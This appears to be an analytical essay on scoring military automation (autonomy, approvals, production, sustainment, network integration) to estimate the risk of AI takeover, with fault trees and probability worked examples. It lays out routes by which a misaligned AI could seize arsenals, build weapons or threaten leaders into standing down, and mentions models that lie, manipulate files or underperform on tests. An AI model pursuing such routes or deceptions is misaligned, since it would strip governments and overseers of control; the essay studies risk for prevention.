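# Linking military automation indicators to an estimate of AI takeover risk

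## Why the automation of armies bears on AI takeover, and what the five measures are

Military automation is the transfer of an armed force's work from people to machines. The best-known examples are weapons that find and hit targets with little human help, but the term also covers automating weapons production, fuelling, repair, and the networks that carry orders. Governments are pressing ahead with it. In September 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth set out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth top-level headquarters running US operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In Ukraine, drones make over 95 percent of battlefield strikes, if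 the figure from former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov is correct (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

Some researchers worry that an AI system with its own aims might one day turn a government's own automated forces against it. Data about armies can help estimate how likely this is, but only after an analyst makes several choices that the data don't settle.

### Misalignment and takeover

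An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones its developers and users intended. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their goals in directly, so a system can do well on every test and still have learned a goal its developers would reject. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI far more capable than people is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Even readers who find this too confident may want to know what such a system could do with an army.

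Misalignment differs from breakdown in that a misaligned system pursues an aim of its own. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, in part because its operators did not understand what the automation was doing. The Patriot had no such aim. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, discusses this case alongside the newer problem of AI models that lie to users, manipulate files or deliberately underperform on tests. It calls this behaviour a "new kind of insider threat" for militaries.

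AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over what states and their armed forces do, without people having directed them to and against the will of those who governed the states. This definition excludes a coup in which a general uses drones to seize the capital, because a person directed the machines. It also excludes a drone swarm that operates out of control until its crew cuts the link, because the swarm has not gained lasting control. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers does not qualify because it controls no state. The definition also leaves out a government that willingly hands a decision to a machine and can take it back.

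Takeover should not be confused with "loss of control" or "defeat", though both terms are often used for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for any case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which could happen without military force. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* uses "defeat" for an outcome in which everyone could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, which is much worse than takeover has to be.

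In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. If the systems on two opposing sides were both badly misaligned, Cotra argues, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), who once commanded a company in the US military, thinks a takeover by military force is unlikely. Both arguments depend on how far armed forces come to work without people.

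### The need for people as a check on force

A ruler who wants to misuse an army needs other people to cooperate, and some of them may not. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes armies as hierarchies that demand obedience but leave a little room for independent judgment. A unit may question an order that does not fit what it sees on the ground, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. A corrupt order from the top is therefore not carried out automatically.

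Sometimes the check on a military system is one person with a few minutes to decide. In 1983 a computerized Soviet early warning system detected an apparent American missile launch. The officer Stanislav Petrov correctly believed the alarm was false and decided not to alert his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that most people picture this story when they ask for a human "in the loop", but doubts that a human presence is enough.

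Other checks are slower. Chile's military used Hawker Hunter jets in the coup of September 1973. The following year, workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to repair the jets' engines, and they kept up the boycott for four years, according to the STUC, Scotland's trade union federation. By then no other plant in the world serviced those engines, according to Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018). The STUC says the boycott grounded half of Chile's air force, while Jacobin says it grounded most of it. But the boycott began after the coup had succeeded, and the dictatorship outlasted it. Mechanics who refuse to work can weaken a force over months, but they can do little to stop a seizure of power that is over in a day.

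None of these people needed to know who was behind the order they resisted, so the same check would work against an AI as well as a general, and removing it helps both. Torges names three parties that could exploit a force with few people left in it: outside hackers, insiders planning a coup, and misaligned AI systems within the force. A rise in automation is therefore evidence about several dangers, and an analyst estimating the risk of AI takeover has to separate that risk from the others. The check can also fail, because an AI might get people to do the work by deceiving, threatening or paying them. Steckler counts persuasion among the approaches an AI would have to consider.

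### The five measures

Five measures track how much of this check remains. A higher score on any of the first four means less need for people, and a higher score on the fifth, integration, means that more of the force can be reached through one network.

Autonomy is the share of the fighting itself, from finding a target to striking it, that machines can do unaided. It could remove the check that comes from needing soldiers to do the shooting. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator. Counting drones does not measure autonomy, because most of the "AI-enabled" drones now in the field still have pilots, as Steckler points out. Fedorov's 95 percent could therefore be consistent with quite a low score for autonomy.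 Measurement is also difficult because, as Tan (2026) finds in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, there is no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Control released is how far a force lets its machines act without human approval, as distinct from autonomy, which is what the machines are able to do. Torges gives the example of a lead drone that receives a broad order, such as suppressing the air defenses in a sector, and works out the individual attacks for the rest of its swarm. A person has approved the order but not each attack. The check here is a person like Petrov, whose approval the system must wait for. This check can weaken even if the rules stay the same, because time pressure and complexity may leave oversight "more formal than meaningful", in the words of *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI.

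Production is the share of the work of making weapons and ammunition that machines do. Suppose a shell factory once needed 400 workers on a shift and now needs 20. The 400 could stop the supply by striking, but the 20 could do so only if the machines wouldn't run without them. This example is hypothetical, as is Steckler's discussion of automated arms factories that an AI could seize.

Sustainment is the fuelling, arming, repair and transport that keep a force working after it is built, and the measure is how much of it machines do. People still do a lot of this work by hand. Someone has to switch on a small first-person-view drone before it flies, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults and launch them, as Steckler describes. The East Kilbride check applies here, because an AI that took command of such drones in the air would still need people on the ground to launch the next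 ones.

Integration is the share of the force that someone could reach through a single network. The Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help American commanders find targets, is worth watching because CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) mentions a Pentagon push to make it a formal, lasting program with an expanded role. Dividing control among many people acts as a check, because if a thousand commanders each hold a small part of the force, an intruder has to win over or bypass a great many of them. Torges observes that a handful of nodes is much easier to compromise than a thousand. Steckler's own company held roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and Steckler writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

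All the worked examples use the same two invented forces. The scores in the table are also invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | People whose refusal it tracks | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Soldiers who do the fighting | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Control released | Officers who must approve | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Production | Workers who make arms | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sustainment | Mechanics and supply crews | 0.1 | 0.5 |
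| Integration | Commanders of separate parts of the force | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Force A's fighting is largely automated and controlled through one network, but people make most of its munitions and do nearly all of its fuelling and repair. Force B is half automated on all five measures. The plain average of the five scores is 0.5 for both forces. Unlike in Force B, though, an AI that got into Force A's network would control a great deal of firepower but have very little means of sustaining it.

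### From a fact about a force to a probability of takeover

To use invented numbers again, "60 percent of engagements ran without human approval" is a fact about a force that anyone with the logs can check, while "Takeover is 3 percent likely this decade" is a judgment about an event that has never happened. Fedorov's 95 percent is a real figure of the checkable kind. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a judgment in September 2026, putting the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. Hubinger's also concerns extinction, so it is not an estimate of takeover.

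The 60 percent could still serve as an indicator, which is something observable that an analyst uses as evidence about something not observed. A doctor uses body temperature in this way, as evidence of an infection. But the doctor knows from many past patients how fever and infection go together, and nobody has a record of past takeovers. An analyst has to supply the connection, and it has seven parts:

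- an event, so that "3 percent" is 3 percent of something definite;
- a route, meaning one way in which an AI could come to hold decisive force, with the conditions it requires (unapproved engagements matter a lot if the AI hijacks drones, and much less if it blackmails a president);
- scales, which turn "60 percent of engagements" into a score that can stand beside a score for engine repair;
- weights, the factors that fix how much each measure counts;
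- a combining rule, the formula that makes one number of the five, such as an average or the minimum;
- an assumed capability, the level of AI ability that the estimate takes as given, since a force that is safe from a weak system may not be safe from a strong one;
- a probability model, which links all this to a chance of the event.

A composite index is a single number computed from several indicators using set scales, weights and a combining rule. Force A's average of 0.5 is a very simple example. It is not a probability of takeover, and a force that scores 0.6 is not necessarily a fifth more dangerous than Force A.

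A probability model usually works with conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is the case: the chance of a fever is low for a person picked at random and high given that the person has flu. Let M stand for a capable, misaligned AI attempting to seize power this decade, and T for takeover in the same period. If takeover can come about only through such an attempt, then

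P(T) = P(M) × P(T | M),

where the upright bar reads "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt has a 10 percent chance and would succeed 30 percent of the time. The product is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, the 3 percent of the example. Now suppose that an attempt has only a 1 percent chance. The army has not changed at all, and the answer falls to 0.3 percent. The five measures bear mainly on P(T | M), the chance of success. They have little to offer on P(M), except that an AI might be readier to try where it expected to win.

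Researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing loss-of-control risk as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who sorted loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence, expressly declined to estimate the likelihood of any of them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports little direct historical or empirical evidence on how armed conflict short of great-power war affects that likelihood.

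### Whether such an index already exists

Searches in December 2026 found no published index built on the five measures. This is only modest evidence that none exists, because there was just one query each for the web, arXiv preprints since 2025 and recent news, and three queries can easily miss something.

The nearest thing they turned up is Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026), a monthly figure for how far AI has taken over. It draws on twelve public measures, grouped in five parts. Zero is where each measure stood on the day ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and 100 is the point at which AI would effectively be in charge. A weighted average of the October scores gives

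0.32 × 65.3 + 0.22 × 51.0 + 0.20 × 24.8 + 0.14 × 16.5 + 0.12 × 54.3 = 45.9,

and a deduction of 5.4 for AI rules in force brings that to 40.5. The index rose 11.5 points over the previous twelve months. At that pace the remaining 59.5 points would take a little over five years, and so the Bureau of AI projects the "end of human control" for December 2031.

The arithmetic is correct, but the date depends almost entirely on what 100 is taken to mean. None of the five parts is military. They include code changes that AI agents make on the software site GitHub, Big Tech's spending, and the number of times courts have caught material that AI made up. The estimate needs an argument for why a certain amount of these should add up to the end of human control. When the Bureau of AI tests its weights by moving them by up to 10 points, 80 percent of the results fall between 37.8 and 43.5. That range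 covers doubt about the weights but not the far larger doubt about the endpoint. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still lists finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a task for researchers.

The anonymous website *Geopolitical Intelligence* publishes a "Global AI Threat Index", which is closer to the military subject but a weaker candidate. The index runs from 0 to 10 and draws on procurement notices, satellite images, financial data and the site's analysts' assessments. A score of 10 means active conflict fought with AI, or an imminent and highly probable threat. Two governments that fully control their AI weapons could therefore push the index to 10 by going to war with each other.

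## Naming the event and the routes to it

Data on military automation could help estimate the risk of at least three different disasters: an AI takeover, a coup by people using AI, and a large accident, such as automated weapons starting a war that neither government wanted. An analyst has to first choose which one to estimate, because the same fact about an army can matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for another.

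### Takeover, coup or accident

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways to stage such a coup. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, but advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company might build secretly loyal military robots that pass every security test and later seize power for that person. A few officials might keep exclusive access to an AI with superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion or cyberattack. People would direct the AI in each case, so none of these is an AI takeover.

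An accident does not require a plotter. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that the tech world is too preoccupied with imaginary doomsdays to attend to a real danger that arose between nuclear powers. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, explains why such dangers are hard to eliminate through engineering. Autonomy is most useful where decisions must be very fast or communications have failed. In those same conditions, current AI models are most fragile, operators are most inclined to trust the machine over their own judgment, and no human fail-safe exists.

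The difference between the events shows up clearly in control released. A force in which the president must personally approve every strike would score close to zero. That rule gives some protection against accidents, provided the president has time to think, and it would hinder a misaligned AI, but it would do nothing to stop a coup by the president. Protection against a coup depends on how many different people have to agree, which a score based on whether somebody approved doesn't measure.

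Production and sustainment matter most for a takeover, because it has to last. They matter less for a coup that succeeds in a day, and hardly at all for an accident that is over in minutes. Integration matters for all three, because it determines how far one faulty instruction can spread and how much of the force someone or something seizing power can reach.

Someone estimating accident risk might therefore average only autonomy, control released and integration. With the invented scores, Force A then gets 0.73 and Force B gets 0.5, although the two tie when all five measures are included.

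Safeguards can also affect the risks of AI takeover and a human-led coup differently. Torges borrows three kinds from nuclear command. The first ensures that a force acts only on genuine orders, for example by cryptographic authentication. The second limits how much of the force any one node can reach. The third checks the orders themselves, for example by requiring two parties to commit the force or letting units refuse on narrow legal grounds. Commanders have good reason to install the first two, which protect their control, but tend to resist the third, which constrains them. If Torges is right about these incentives, an army could become harder for a misaligned AI to hijack while remaining just as useful to a general planning a coup.

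"Takeover" needs a precise definition before anyone can estimate its probability. An invented but workable definition could be that, by the end of 2035, AI systems have controlled the armed forces of at least one nuclear-armed state for a year, without anyone directing them to and against the will of that state's government. The probability would be lower if the definition named a particular state, and higher if it extended the date to 2060 or required only a week of control.

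The estimate also needs a rule for classifying mixed cases. If generals seize power with an AI's help and then discover that it no longer takes their orders, their coup has turned into an AI takeover. Adding separate estimates for coups and takeovers would count that case twice.

Steckler would prefer AI safety advocates to focus on dangers well short of takeover, because national security officials are likely to dismiss the dramatic scenarios and many remedies for the smaller dangers would also help with the larger one. This may be good advice about what to campaign for, but an index of accident risk still doesn't measure takeover risk.

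### Three routes to decisive force

According to Steckler, a takeover by force has three preconditions: the AI must want to take over, it must be physically able to defeat or deter militaries, and people must be careless enough to give it the power. Military data are relevant mainly to the last two, in ways that depend on the route.

The AI might take control of the existing arsenal. In the most common version, the military has already handed control to AI-enabled drones and other systems it has built. Steckler also includes seizing equipment only to stop the armed forces from fighting back. That would require less autonomy, since an AI could disable a jet that only a human can fly.

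Alternatively, the AI might build its own arsenal by constructing autonomous factories, taking over automated ones, or persuading enough people to do the manufacturing. Cotra describes a version with people in charge, in which a company keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. That would be a coup or something like one, but a misaligned AI would need much the same physical means.

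Or militaries might not fight at all. The AI could threaten, extort or cajole political or military leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, and the forces might comply. It could also gain control of something so powerful that resistance seemed too risky; Steckler's example is the American nuclear arsenal.

The table breaks each route into conditions and marks the measures that say something about them.

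| Route | What has to be true | Measures that inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the existing arsenal | Machines can do a decisive share of the fighting without crews | Autonomy |
| | The AI can send orders to that share | Integration |
| | The machines act without a person's approval | Control released |
| | They keep working until resistance ends | Sustainment; production in a long war |
| Building a new arsenal | Factories can make weapons with few willing workers | Production |
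| | Materials and power keep reaching the factories | None |
| | Nobody discovers and stops the work in time | None |
| | The new weapons can fight and stay supplied without people | Autonomy and sustainment, roughly |
| Getting militaries to stand down | Leaders give in to threats or persuasion | None |
| | Their forces obey the order to stand down | Autonomy, control released and integration |
| | People do not organize resistance later | None |

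The entry says "roughly" because the measures describe the existing force, and an AI with its own factories might build something different. Automation makes the stand-down route easier, because soldiers might question or ignore a suspicious order to lay down their arms, whereas machines on a single network would stop. But a government could also lose power this way with an army that scored zero on all five measures, if its leaders gave in and its soldiers obeyed them.

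The five measures therefore cover the first route fairly well and the second partly. They omit the most important condition for the third, which is whether the leaders would give in.

### The routes as a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. The failure is at the top, and gates connect it to its causes. An AND gate means that every cause has to occur, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For example, a car cannot stop if its foot brake AND its handbrake fail, and the foot brake fails if the fluid leaks OR the pedal breaks.

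A tree for takeover by force looks like this in words:

- Takeover by force requires all of the following (AND):
  - a capable, misaligned AI attempts it;
  - the AI gains decisive force by at least one route (OR):
    - it takes the existing arsenal, for which all four conditions in the table must hold (AND);
    - it builds a new arsenal, for which all four of that route's conditions must hold (AND);
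    - militaries stand down, for which leaders must give in, forces must obey, and resistance must not form later (AND);
  - the AI keeps control afterwards.

Most of the conditions at the bottom have their own gates. For example, seized weapons keep working long enough if the fight ends before their fuel runs out, OR if machines can refuel and repair them, OR if people do that work because the AI has deceived, threatened or paid them. Force A's sustainment score of 0.1 nearly rules out the second route but not the other two, so its reliance on mechanics makes a takeover harder but still possible.

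Entering the scores themselves into the gates would be a mistake. Force A's score of 0.1 means that machines do a tenth of the sustainment work, not that an AI has a 10 percent chance of keeping the force supplied.

Cybersecurity specialists use a related diagram, the attack graph, which shows the stepping stones an attacker might use and which of them make others possible. Morgan S (2026) sketches one in *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, arguing that any single takeover story is one of exponentially many. The essay distinguishes an AI's abilities, such as skill at hacking, from the physical equipment it starts with. An AI already in charge of a large robot army might have little left to do except disable its off switch. In fault-tree terms, the military's own decisions would have met most of the conditions on the first route before the AI did anything.

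### Steckler's case that the steps are too many

Steckler's main objection is that armies are nowhere near this condition. The US military has over 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate nearly all of this equipment, which is generally under physical guard and has no connection to the internet. An AI could not use it until the military replaced much of it with systems that, in Steckler's view, remain theoretical. Even the AI in today's drones is mostly narrow, built for a particular job, unlike the general-purpose models in takeover scenarios.

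Replacing all that would take a long time, if the past is a guide. Some US Army cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made mounted cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in nuclear command and control until 2019.

Drone adoption has started slowly in places. Steckler's *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (2026) goes back to 2006, when an Army brigade in Iraq first paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and, as its title suggests, is critical of what came next. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) counts eight bottlenecks to adoption.

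Steckler thinks the worst scenarios are improbable by default because a takeover requires overcoming every obstacle, which creates a "compounding unlikelihood". Steckler grants that none of the obstacles is insurmountable, and that readers may be tempted to dismiss each in turn as something a superintelligence could overcome. The time armies take to automate also helps, because the world will become more alert to AI risks in the meantime.

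The point about crews and missing connections describes 2026 well. It bears directly on autonomy and integration, and the American force is far from the top of the scale on both. The historical examples are weaker because they show how long armies keep old equipment, which is a poor guide to how quickly they add new equipment. By Steckler's own account, tanks were overrunning positions while those last cavalry units were still on horseback. An AI would need only a share of the force large enough to defeat the rest, and a military could acquire that share while its old equipment stayed in service. The crewed remainder still matters because it could fight back, but none of the five measures compares the strength of the two parts.

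### The pressure to automate

Searches in December 2026 found no direct reply to Steckler, so the opposing case comes mostly from people writing about something else. Cotra's essay on companies and nations appeared in June, nearly five months before Steckler's post, which quotes Cotra as a leading example of the view it disputes. Steckler also cites an August 2026 post by Khursheed and TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of the field.

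Cotra argues that a country facing an AI-run army would need one of its own, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. This could happen even if governments don't trust their AI, as long as they fear the alternative more. Steckler objects to the assumption that geopolitical pressure would suddenly make the US military irreversibly reliant on AI, but Cotra's argument is just as strong if the reliance builds up gradually.

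Other writers also describe pressure on militaries to automate. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in an interview that militaries do not necessarily want to take people out of the loop, but that competition may push them to. An analysis in Lawfare adds that war rewards even marginal advantages, that commanders prepare for the worst case, and that procurement rules allow fast-tracked or classified purchases. Torges thinks that once an adversary automates, matching it can become a "forced move". Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious with fully autonomous systems, but warn that competition could easily rush them.

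All this shows that competitive pressure exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast that pressure works. Fedorov's figure for Ukraine, if right, suggests that a war can transform an army's weapons within a few years, but most "AI-enabled" drones there still have pilots. A takeover depends on removing the people, which competition did much more slowly than it changed the weapons.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Cotra writes that militaries would "eventually" become wholly dependent on AI and gives no date. Steckler says the change would take substantial time. Both could be correct, in which case a takeover through existing arsenals would be unlikely by 2030 but a serious possibility by 2060, so an estimate of its probability needs to specify a date.

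Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, considers a much shorter period. He estimates a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) summarizes the scenario, in which AI agents take over their own company, then the internet's infrastructure, then the US government. Christiano puts the risk over the next year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If an AI could take over without an automated army, slow military procurement would be much less reassuring.

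### What many steps do to a probability

Steckler attaches no figure to the compounding argument, but it is easy to test with invented ones. Suppose that a route has five steps and that each has a 0.5 chance of happening. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance of all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. In general, the chance that several steps all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. These conditional chances may be far above 0.5 if the steps have a common cause.

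An arms race would be such a cause. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of a severe one. If it happens, each step has a 0.9 chance, because the same fear that leads an army to buy autonomous weapons also leads it to connect them, stop requiring approvals and automate the factories. Without the race, each step has a 0.1 chance. Taken alone, each step still has a 0.5 chance, exactly as before. But the chance of all five is now

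0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30,

which is more than nine times higher. A weaker link, with 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, gives about 0.09. If the steps always happened or failed together, the answer would be 0.5.

The number of steps also depends partly on how someone describes the route. Splitting the five steps into ten, each with a probability of 0.5, would lower the result to about 0.001 even though nothing in the world had changed. Splitting a step leaves the estimate unchanged only if the probabilities of its parts multiply to the probability of the original step.

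A similar problem arises in Cotra's scenario, in which rival armies' AI systems could cooperate even if their goals differed, because companies are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways. If each side's system has a 0.2 chance of being severely misaligned (an invented figure), the chance that both are is 0.04 if the two are independent, but it could be as high as 0.2 if the same training flaw would affect both. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. How much this protects them depends on whether the providers' mistakes are also independent.

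With an OR gate, each added route raises the total. Three independent routes, each with a chance of 0.03, give about a 0.09 chance that at least one succeeds. *AI 2027* is a fictional account of the next few years in which American and Chinese AI systems cooperate against both governments. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, complains that each successive passage is less likely than the last and that the scenario comes with no serious analysis of alternatives. The first complaint is a good reason to doubt that one detailed story will come true. The second is a reason not to treat that story's low probability as the probability of takeover, since the alternatives might include other takeovers.

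The number of takeover routes open to an AI depends on its capabilities. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily, by a wide variety of paths. For a weaker system, several routes may be closed, and the remaining one may depend on what the military has automated.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on an OR gate. Suppose all three routes have five steps and depend on the same arms race, with the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each route then has a 0.30 chance of success. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 0.65. Because they all depend on the race, it is 0.47. The routes tend to succeed or fail together, so having three of them helps an AI less than it would if they were independent.

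These figures are also only the chance that an attempt succeeds, if one is made. Multiplying 0.47 by the earlier invented 10 percent chance of an attempt gives about 0.05, and any chance that the AI fails to keep control would lower this further.

So the multiplication that gives 0.03 does not safely justify dismissing takeover, but Steckler's evidence still matters a good deal. Most of it concerns the shared cause, namely whether competition will push armies into giving up crews, approvals and separate systems all at once. In the invented example, cutting the chance of a severe arms race from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the 0.47 to 0.09. Cutting the chance of one step on every route by the same amount, from 0.9 to 0.5 during a race, reduces the 0.47 only to 0.35.

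## Scoring the five measures so that they can be compared

To find out whether an army is giving up its crews, approvals and separate systems at the same time, an analyst has to compare very different facts, such as a list of autonomous weapons, the number of strikes in a day and the number of mechanics in a workshop. Some of the choices the analyst makes in turning these facts into scores can change which of two forces looks more dangerous.

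### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. Geologists rank minerals by hardness this way, and any other numbers that keep the same order would work just as well. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary.

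*Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) describes a test for which arithmetic a scale allows. A statement passes if switching to another acceptable version of the scale can never change whether it is true. "Twice as hot" fails because 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 26.67 and 4.44. "Twice as heavy" passes because it holds in both pounds and kilograms. By this test, comparing the averages of two groups makes sense on an interval or ratio scale but not on an ordinal one.

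Levels of weapon autonomy are usually ordinal. Suppose an analyst puts a weapon at level 1 if a person finds and strikes the target, level 2 if a machine does part of this, and level 3 if a machine does all of it. Force A has crewed howitzers (1), crewed rocket launchers (1) and drones that find and strike targets on their own (3). Force B has three systems at level 2. As in all these examples, the numbers are invented.

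| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of the three weapon systems | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Average with the labels 1, 2, 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Average after relabelling the levels 1, 2, 10 | 4 | 2 |

Force B is ahead with the first labels and Force A with the second. Someone who thinks full autonomy is a much bigger step than partial autonomy may prefer the second set, but the levels themselves give no reason to choose either.

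The median, or middle value, doesn't have this problem. It is 1 for Force A and 2 for Force B under both sets of labels. But it ignores Force A's drones, which may be the most important fact about that force. The maximum puts Force A ahead under both sets of labels, so the analyst still has to decide whether the median or the maximum answers the right question.

### Which indices keep their order when units change

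Ratio scales can also cause trouble if an index adds quantities with different units. Ebert and Welsch (2003), in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, give an example with two bodies of water. A litre of the first contains 0.08 milligrams of phosphorus and 0.12 grams of suspended solids, and a litre of the second contains 0.14 milligrams and 0.09 grams. Adding the numbers gives 0.20 and 0.23, so the second looks dirtier. If the solids are also measured in milligrams, the sums are 120.08 and 90.14, and the first looks dirtier. Multiplying the two numbers makes the second look dirtier in either case, because the change of unit makes both products 1,000 times larger. An index that added labour hours per shell to repair hours per flight would have the same flaw as the sum.

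Ebert and Welsch (2004) give the general result in *Meaningful environmental indices*, and Welsch sets it out for interval and ratio scales in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. The result assumes that the index has no sudden jumps and never falls when one of its measures rises. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) give the result for ordinal scales in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*.

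| Type of data | What may change | Indices that keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Each measure's unit, separately | The weighted geometric mean, for values above zero |
| Ratio | All units together, by the same factor | Many, including the arithmetic and geometric means |
| Interval | Zero points separately, units together | The weighted arithmetic mean |
| Interval | Zero points and units, all separately | Only an index that uses a single measure |
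| Ordinal, one shared scale | All labels, in the same way | Rules built from minimums and maximums, including the median |
| Ordinal, separate scales | Each measure's labels, separately | Only an index that uses a single measure |

The geometric mean of five scores is the fifth root of their product. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average.

The last row is a problem for any index built from expert grades. If one panel grades autonomy from 1 to 3 and another grades repair from "manual" to "automatic", no formula can combine the grades without a further judgment about how they compare. One remedy is to have a single panel grade all five measures on a shared scale, such as how much each one would help an AI. The median or minimum of those grades would then not depend on how the grades were labelled, though their average still would.

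Counting how many measures rose can also give inconsistent results. In a hypothetical case from Welsch, two of three pollutants rise from the first period to the second, and two of the three rise from the second to the third, yet two of the three are lower in the third period than in the first. A yearly bulletin that called an army "more automated" whenever most of its measures had risen could therefore report an increase every year, even if the army was less automated at the end than at the start by the same rule.

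### What a share leaves open

A share from 0 to 1 avoids most of these problems. Dividing the hours of repair work that machines do by all hours of repair work cancels the unit, so measuring in minutes would give the same share. A share of zero means that machines do none of the work. Comparing the average scores of Force A and Force B therefore passes the formal test.

But passing the test doesn't make half-automated repair as dangerous as half-automated targeting. Roberts and colleagues describe a similar problem with air pollution. An early American index added up pollutants by weight, and carbon monoxide came to more than half of the total. This was meaningful, since it was true in any unit of weight, but it was misleading because a ton of carbon monoxide does far less harm than a ton of nitrogen dioxide. The health standards of the time allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide over 24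 hours and only 330 of nitrogen dioxide. When a later index divided each pollutant by its permitted level, carbon monoxide fell to just over 2 percent of the total.

Weights can correct for such differences only if each further step along a measure adds the same amount of danger, which may not be true. Automating the first half of repair might change little if aircraft still cannot fly without the other half. Danger would then rise slowly at first and quickly later, which squaring each score would roughly represent. The squared scores average 0.33 for Force A and 0.25 for Force B. Alternatively, the first steps might matter most, because they let a force keep operating if its mechanics go on strike briefly. Taking square roots instead gives averages of 0.67 for Force A and 0.71 for Force B. The two forces tie at 0.5 only if danger is assumed to rise in a straight line, and nothing in the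 data supports that assumption.

The UN's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, makes an adjustment of this kind. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), it uses the logarithm of income because each additional dollar probably expands what people can do by less than the one before. Economists can at least study what people do with extra income, but nobody has comparable evidence on how takeover risk changes as repair becomes more automated.

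### Choosing what the share is a share of

"Eighty percent autonomous" could mean 80 percent of a force's weapons, its attacks or its explosive power. Suppose Force A owns 900 autonomous drones, 60 crewed howitzers and 40 crewed rocket launchers. Each drone can deliver 2 kg of explosive a day, and each crewed weapon 200 kg. Last month the drones carried out 800 of the force's 1,000 attacks. Military planners estimate that defeating the crewed part of the force would take 3,000 of these drones.

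| Denominator | Calculation | Autonomy score |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms (individual weapons) | 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Engagements | 800 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Firepower | 1,800 kg of 21,800 kg a day | 0.08 |
| Decisive force | 900 of the 3,000 drones that victory would take | 0.30 |

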